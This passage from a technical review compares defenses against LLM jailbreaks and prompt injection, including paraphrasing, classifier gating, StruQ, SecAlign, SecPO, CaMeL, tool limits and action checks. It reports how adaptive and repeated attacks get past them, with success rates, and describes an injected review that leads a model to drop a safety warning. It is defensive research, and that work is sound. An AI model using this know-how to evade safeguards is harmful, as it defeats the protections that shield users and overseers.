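Even in the fixed test, paraphrasing stopped only eight more of the 300 attacks on Qwen than no defense did, which could be chance. On Llama it stopped 24 more, which is probably a real effect. The weak result on Qwen fits the earlier tests against prose attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues did not test paraphrasing against repeated attempts, so the adaptive results apply to it only by analogy.

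Attack success rates rose by 8 to 37 points against every defense they tested adaptively. The layered defense was the strongest on both models, yet the attack success rate against it on Qwen rose from 9.7% to 45.0%. The ranking of the defenses could also change. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder did equally well in the fixed test, but an attacker with ten attempts beat spotlighting almost twice as often as the self-reminder. A developer who relied on the fixed test could easily have picked the weaker defense.

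These defenses change a given prompt the same way every time. Repeated attempts still helped because the attacker kept writing new prompts and the target model sampled its answers. A guardrail can therefore be vulnerable to repeated attempts even if it rewrites every prompt predictably.

The results also show that repeated attempts are far from independent. If they were independent, undefended Qwen's 34.0% success rate would rise to 98% after ten tries, but the attacker reached only 74.3%. The 34.0% comes from ready-made prompts, and the attacker's own first attempts may have succeeded at a different rate, but the two rates were always within 7 points of each other. Even a starting rate of 27% would rise to 96% with independent attempts. Later attempts probably add less because some behaviors are easy to obtain and others very hard, which leaves mostly the hard ones. For the layered defense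 on Qwen, independent attempts would reach 64% instead of the observed 45.0%, but a 7-point difference in the starting rate could explain that gap.

Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 behaviors with a new random seed, both for undefended Qwen and for Qwen with the layered defense. About a quarter of the behaviors changed outcome between runs, but the total number of successes stayed the same, at 72 without the defense and 48 with it.

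In another version of the test, the attacker never saw the model's replies and learned only that each attempt had failed. It still succeeded on 70 of the 100 behaviors without a defense and 41 with the layered one, compared with 33 and 11 in the fixed test. Reading the replies added 2 successes without a defense and 7 with the layered one, and neither increase was statistically significant. So on Qwen, most of the attacker's gain came from having more attempts, not from learning how the defense responded.

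The layered defense also raised false refusals on the harmless XSTest prompts, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Most of these refusals came from the changes to the prompt. The review of the answer caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 false refusals and 4 of Llama's 64.

Both models are small by current standards, and the control experiments covered only Qwen. A real attacker could also try more than ten times, which would raise the success rates. However, successful attacks were fairly specific to their target. When the researchers replayed each attack that had beaten a defended Qwen once against Llama with the same defense, only 7% worked. This is another reason that testing a defense on a collection of old attacks can make it look better than it is.

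### A classifier that chose what to rewrite

Bayoumi and colleagues had first tried a design that needed less processing. A classifier scored each prompt, and the system paraphrased and spotlighted only the prompts flagged as risky. Ordinary users would then mostly get answers to their prompts as written.

The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts (39%) as safe, so the target model received them with no defense. These prompts accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on this design. A cleared prompt was about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one. In the fixed test, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on Qwen and 14.7% on Llama, compared with 20.3% and 7.0% when the system spotlighted every prompt. The researchers abandoned the classifier and accepted more false refusals.

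This is the old mistake of checking too early. A better rewriter could not have helped with the 116 cleared prompts, because they would never have reached it.

### Adaptive tests of paraphrasing

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested paraphrasing as a defense for two agents, one based on Vicuna-7B and one on Llama3-8B. Each agent's own model paraphrased the outside content the agent read. In each of 100 test cases, that content contained an instruction to harm the user or steal data. Attacks optimized without regard to the paraphraser succeeded 53% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 8% on the Llama agent. Attacks designed to account for it succeeded 79% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 54% on the Llama agent.

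Simple injected instructions had succeeded 56% and 9% of the time against the undefended agents. An attacker who planned for the paraphraser therefore did much better than an unsophisticated attacker facing no defense. The adaptive attacks were also far more elaborate, so this comparison doesn't show that paraphrasing made the agents more vulnerable.

These attackers had full access to both models and their instructions, which an outsider attacking a commercial service would not have. The study also measured how well carefully prepared attacks worked, not the effect of repeated attempts. Like the attacks on random image resizing, these attacks raised the chance of success on a single attempt.

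Google's researchers included paraphrasing among eight defenses for Gemini 2.0. Against attacks prepared on an undefended model, paraphrasing was only marginally successful. Of the other three defenses that altered the prompt, two were also only marginally successful, while a warning placed after the untrusted text did better. The researchers then ran three kinds of attack directly against each defended model. In 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defense, these direct attacks worked at least as well as the prepared ones.

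In the other eight, the adaptive attack did worse. Google's report on Gemini suggests an explanation from image research: the defended model gave the attack program noisy or misleading signals but remained vulnerable to attacks prepared elsewhere. Random paraphrasing could produce such noise. A developer who tests a random guardrail should therefore also try attacks optimized against the undefended model, because an adaptive attack may fail even when the guardrail is vulnerable.

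In tests by Kaneko and colleagues, paraphrasing barely hindered PAIR on Llama 3. PAIR works by trial and error and has no access to the rewriter's internals, so the weakness doesn't depend on the full access that Zhan and colleagues assumed.

The same pattern appears beyond paraphrasing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates for most were near zero. None of the 12 was a paraphraser, but one was spotlighting, which also changes the prompt. Attacks on spotlighting had a success rate as low as 1% in a fixed test and above 95% in the adaptive test.

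Rewriting the target model's answers has held up better against informed attackers. Against X-Teaming, *D-Judge* cut the attack success rate from 72.2% to 17.0% even when the attacker told its judge model that the answers might have been reworded. When the attacker kept refining its prompts after reaching the judge's top score, the defense was weaker but still cut the rate from 73.0% to 30.8%.

This is compatible with the finding that attackers on Qwen lost little when they couldn't read the replies, because an accurate classifier in that experiment still ended the attack as soon as an attempt succeeded. *D-Judge* interferes with judging whether an attempt succeeded, so an attacker may stop too early or pursue the wrong prompt. A person who can recognize a useful answer would be harder to mislead.

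### What randomness is worth

Random rewording differs from classical normalization, but the evidence gives little reason to rely on it for security. It works against attacks that need an exact string, but so does almost any other change to the prompt. Voting across several altered copies of the prompt makes it more dependable, but only when most copies defeat the attack, and attackers have a strong incentive to find prompts for which they don't.

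Repeated attempts are the more serious problem, with or without randomness. Paraphrasing has failed adaptive tests on small open models, both against attackers with full access and against attackers who only kept revising their prompts. These tests don't show how quickly an attacker's chances grow with each new attempt against a random paraphraser, or how well one would protect the newest large models. Until someone measures that, a low attack success rate from a single round of fixed prompts is best read as the chance of success on the first try.

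## Which classical repairs work for language models?

If rewriting prompts can't reliably stop persistent attackers, developers need other protections, and ordinary software offers several. Copying data before checking it is easy to apply to language models, because a guardrail can pass along the exact string it checked. Other repairs depend on a written specification or a strict parser, which a language model doesn't have.

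### Rejecting ambiguous input

Early internet engineers told programmers to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". A program that follows this robustness principle may accept a faulty message and infer the intended meaning. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) explains why the Internet Architecture Board no longer considers such tolerance best practice in every situation.

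Thomson and Schinazi object to tolerance mainly because it lets faults become permanent. For example, some servers cut the connection if the opening message of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, ended with an empty extension. These servers were too common to ignore, so developers changed their clients to never send an empty extension last, and every new client then needed the same workaround. They consider the harm most serious when security depends on both sides interpreting a message the same way, because two tolerant programs may repair the same faulty message differently and create an interpretation mismatch.

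Thomson and Schinazi recommend that specifications state how to handle faulty input and that programs stop with an error when they receive something the specification doesn't cover. HTTP-Normalizer, which rejected most of the firewall bypasses in its test, takes a similar approach. But they also say that strictness needs strong support from a specification, and that some flexibility may make sense when people write the input themselves, as they do with HTML. Both points count against strict rules for prompts.

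A guardrail could still apply strict rules to the parts of a prompt that have a specification. It could reject bytes that aren't valid Unicode, token IDs from users who should be sending text, and copies of the reserved markers that separate a user's message from the developer's instructions. If an application expects a date or a file number, the guardrail could reject anything else in that field. These rules would probably block little ordinary writing.

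Rules against text that merely looks odd would block much more. Persian text needs invisible characters, programmers paste Base64 for legitimate reasons, and a Russian student may mix alphabets when asking about an English word. Even a ban on mixing alphabets within a word would catch Russian speakers who add Cyrillic endings to brand names written in Latin letters. These are judgments about likely effects, and the number of legitimate prompts each rule would block is untested.

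An honest user can at least learn from a rejection what to change, which is why Thomson and Schinazi favor explicit error messages. An attacker would learn from the message too, although reading the replies helped attackers little in the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues.

### Parsing once and passing on the result

Many HTML sanitizers failed because the browser parsed their output again. *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* (Braun, 2025) describes how Braun and other browser developers designed a built-in sanitizer that avoids the second parse.

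The two parses can give different results because the meaning of HTML depends on where it appears. For instance, a table column is valid only inside a table. A sanitizer library usually parses the text as a separate document, while the browser parses it as part of a particular element on the page.

The new method, setHTML, belongs to the element that will hold the text. It parses the text once in that context, removes the dangerous parts of the result, and puts the rest straight into the page. Braun originally wanted a function that returned a clean string, but a developer could have inserted that string in the wrong place, so the final version returns nothing.

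Developers can still undo setHTML's protection by turning the cleaned HTML back into a string and inserting it with the older innerHTML feature, as MDN's web reference page *Element* warns. Browser support is also incomplete. Firefox 148 was the first browser to include the new sanitizer, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026). web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* also lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 146, but none in Safari.

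A prompt guardrail has no equivalent parsed result to pass on, because the target model receives one sequence of tokens and infers which of them are instructions. The nearest counterpart is to send instructions and data separately and train the model to treat them differently.

### Training a model to separate instructions from data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection with older attacks in which data passed for a command. In early payphone systems, a 2,600-hertz tone on the voice line signaled to the telephone switch that the caller had hung up. Callers discovered they could make free calls by playing the tone into the handset. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Database programmers use a similar repair, the prepared statement, in which a program sends the command and the values separately so that the database never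 runs a value as a command.

StruQ imitates this with a front end and a specially trained model. The front end puts the instruction and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens. It also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, and repeats this until none remain, because deleting one copy can join the text around it into another. Some of the model's training examples have an extra instruction in the data section, and the correct answer given for them responds only to the original instruction.

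In tests on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, StruQ cut the success rate of handwritten attacks from as high as 96% to no more than 2%. It was less effective against automated attacks. TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral, while GCG's fell only from 97% to 58% on Llama and from 99% to 56% on Mistral. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, offer an explanation for these failures. StruQ's training rewards the right answer but never shows the model a wrong one. A language model can give so many different answers that making one more likely does little to make a particular bad answer less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers and minimizes

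−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]).

Here x is an input that contains an injected instruction, y⁺ is the answer to the user's instruction, and y⁻ is the answer to the injected one. π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before training, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻ under π than it was under π₀.

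Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. The table gives the success rate of the strongest automated attack on each model, in percent.

| Defense | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 97 |
| StruQ | 27 | 45 |
| SecAlign | 1 | 8 |

A larger successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), cut attack success on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that later adaptive attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time.

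Chen, Peng and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the earlier systems, identify two causes. Meta-SecAlign's training used only simple attacks, and its formula kept the model close to the undefended version even on inputs that contained an attack. SecPO instead compares the model with how the undefended version behaves when the attack is absent:

π_target(· | x with the injection) = π₀(· | x without it).

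SecPO also trains on attacks that a program has improved over 240 attempts. The researchers applied SecPO and the older Meta-SecAlign training separately to Qwen3.6-27B, then attacked 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in 81.3% of cases with neither kind of training, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. Meta-SecAlign thus protected only two more cases than no training did, although it had cut attack success from 26.9% to 2.2% in a fixed test on the same benchmark. SecPO didn't lower average scores on six tests of general ability.

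This is the closest a language model comes to a prepared statement, but training only makes the model usually separate commands from values, whereas a database does so by construction. The method also requires the application to label untrusted text correctly. It protects only against prompt injection, because in a jailbreak the harmful instruction comes from the user, in the section the model is supposed to obey.

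### Keeping the original text and a record of changes

A guardrail that rewrites a prompt could also compare the raw text with the normalized version, log what it removed, and test whether the classifier and the target model handle characters the same way. Spotify used a similar check when it rejected any username that changed when normalized a second time.

For language models, *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends the broader rule of treating decoded or transformed text as untrusted until a check has classified it again, and labeling every piece of text with its origin. The recommendation rests on 41 risk patterns, most of which Schwarz observed in tests of commercial models in August and September 2025. In a common pattern, a system treated decoded text or a guess about the user's intent as if someone had authorized it. But the tests measured only the weaknesses, and Schwarz notes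 that the accompanying blueprint for a defense "remains to be evaluated empirically".

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on keeping the original request. It tested 13 defenses against prompt injection on AgentDojo, alone and in combination. In one task, the user wanted the agent to post an exact message to a group chat. A paraphraser changed "can everybody" to "could everyone", so the agent posted the new wording and failed the task. When the agent and a later check also received the original request, the agent posted the right message.

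The researchers made the same repair to a stack of four defenses that included the paraphraser. Completion of harmless tasks rose from 32.5% to 40.0%, a gain of three tasks out of 40. Attack success fell from 0.4% to zero, a difference of one run out of 240. The test therefore shows a small gain in usefulness but doesn't establish whether the repair affects security.

Origin labels helped more in another stack of defenses. Recording where in the document each passage came from, after one defense had cleaned it, raised the number of tasks the agent completed from two to 14 out of 40, while attack success stayed at zero.

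Which components can safely receive the original prompt depends on who wrote it. In prompt injection, the user's request is trustworthy, so the agent can safely read it alongside the paraphrase. In a jailbreak, the original is the attack, so a guardrail can pass it to a classifier or log it, but rewriting offers no protection if the target model also receives the original.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

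File permissions applied no matter how an attacker spelled the path, so they reduced the damage from the IIS flaws. An agent's actions can be limited in a similar way, no matter what text the agent has read.

CaMeL builds such limits into the agent's design. One model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside content. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the emails or web pages and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from, so it can refuse to send a private file to an address that came from a web page, even if the user's request calls for sending something.

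Simpler design patterns limit agents in similar ways. Some let an agent choose from a fixed list of actions without seeing their results, and others make it settle its steps before it reads anything untrusted. Neither injected nor legitimate text can then add a step. If a user asks an agent to deal with the requests in an inbox, the right steps depend on what the emails contain, so the agent can't plan them in advance. Training a model to resist injections limits agents less in this way. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the data is supposed to affect the agent's next action, Qwen completed 71.7% of harmless tasks both with and without SecPO's training.

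Chen, Li and colleagues measured how much several defenses reduce the performance of an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each row of the table covers 40 harmless tasks and 240 runs with fixed attacks, so each harmless task accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The tool limit restricts which tools the agent can use, and the action check compares each proposed tool call with the user's task.

| Defense | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success | Tokens, relative to no defense |
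|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters | 92.5% | 11.2% | 1.29 |
| Tool limit | 52.5% | 4.2% | 0.47 |
| Delimiters and tool limit | 77.5% | 0.4% | 0.60 |
| Action check | 57.5% | 0.8% | 1.20 |
| Paraphrasing and relevance filter | 50.0% | 11.3% | 1.48 |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0.0% | 4.86 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as the undefended agent and used almost five times as many tokens. It may have stopped the attacks partly by failing to act, because in the 240 attacked runs the researchers recorded no tool call that changed anything, even when the user had requested the change. These figures come from one model and a small set of tasks, so CaMeL may do better with other models or tasks.

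Combining delimiters with a tool limit seems to be a much better tradeoff, though its completion rate fell to 70.0% when the researchers doubled the number of tasks, compared with 78.8% for no defense. Pairs that combined a text defense with a tool limit or an action check had an average attack success rate of 1.7%, compared with 7.1% for pairs of two text defenses. The two kinds of pair beat the better of their two members by only 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively, so most of the advantage came from the defenses that limit or check actions.

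### Checking the output

A check on the model's answer runs after the model has decoded the text, so developers don't need a list of every encoding the model might be able to decode. Rewriting the prompt can't hide evidence from this check, because the check examines what the model did with the text.

An output check can miss harmful answers in a language or format that the classifier handles poorly. It can also miss harmful information spread over several answers that each look harmless. After a prompt injection, the harm may not be visible in the answer at all. If hidden text in a product review causes a model to leave a safety warning out of its summary, the summary looks normal, and the classifier would need the source text to detect the omission. Checking also takes time, so the system must either hold back the answer until the check is done or risk showing the user part of a harmful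 one. Some persistent attackers will still get past an output check, as Bayoumi and colleagues' test of a layered defense showed.

A check on an agent's final answer may come too late, because the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. The check has to examine each proposed action before the agent takes it. Chen, Li and colleagues tested such a check. It stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent also completed far fewer harmless tasks.

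In one of their examples, such a check blocked legitimate work. A user asked the agent to post a message in the channel with the most members. The agent read the membership lists and picked the right channel, but the check blocked the message because it hadn't received the lists and couldn't confirm the choice. The agent completed the task in three repeated runs when the researchers gave the check the lists, and was blocked again when they withheld them.

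An action check needs evidence to recognize a legitimate action, but that evidence may contain an attacker's text. Google's strongest defense for Gemini avoided most of this danger by never showing the checker the retrieved email, so the checker couldn't use the email to confirm a choice. A rewriter that cleans the evidence first could help, but only if it keeps the facts the check needs. In two of the cases Chen, Li and colleagues examined, an earlier defense had deleted those facts, and the task still failed when the remaining details were passed on.

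### Keeping a rewriter as one layer

A rewriter that misses some attacks can still make the other defenses more accurate, as decoding did for LlamaGuard, or stop attacks that they handle badly. For example, GCG still succeeded more than half the time against StruQ, while paraphrasing removed nearly all of its effect on Vicuna in tests by Jain and colleagues. Because the first result is for prompt injection and the second is for jailbreaks, they don't show how well the two defenses would work together, and the combination hasn't been tested.

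Layers add the most protection when they fail on different attacks. Delimiters and the tool limit together, for example, let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. But attackers can adapt to a whole stack. When Chen, Li and colleagues wrote attacks specifically for this pair, 8% succeeded, compared with 18% of the same attacks on an undefended agent.

A stack of four defenses, which marked untrusted text, cleaned it twice and checked the agent's actions, also let through 8% of the attacks written for it. Before any repair, it completed only two of the 40 harmless tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defenses. The low completion rate was partly specific to that model, since the same stack completed 47.5% of the tasks on Qwen-Max and 50.0% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The simpler pair still did better on both.

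Some of the interactions came from rewriting text that another program needed unchanged. In one case, a defense that marks untrusted text added its mark to a file number, so the agent requested a file that didn't exist. Exempting file numbers fixed the problem. A mechanical rewriter can follow a rule like that reliably, which makes it easier to combine with other defenses than a paraphraser.

Paraphrasing is harder to justify as a defense layer for agents. Combined with a filter that keeps only relevant text, it reduced successful attacks from about 32 to 27 in 240 runs, but the agent completed 20 harmless tasks instead of 32. It may be more useful in a chat service where the main concern is attacks that depend on exact wording, if users can tolerate having their own wording changed.
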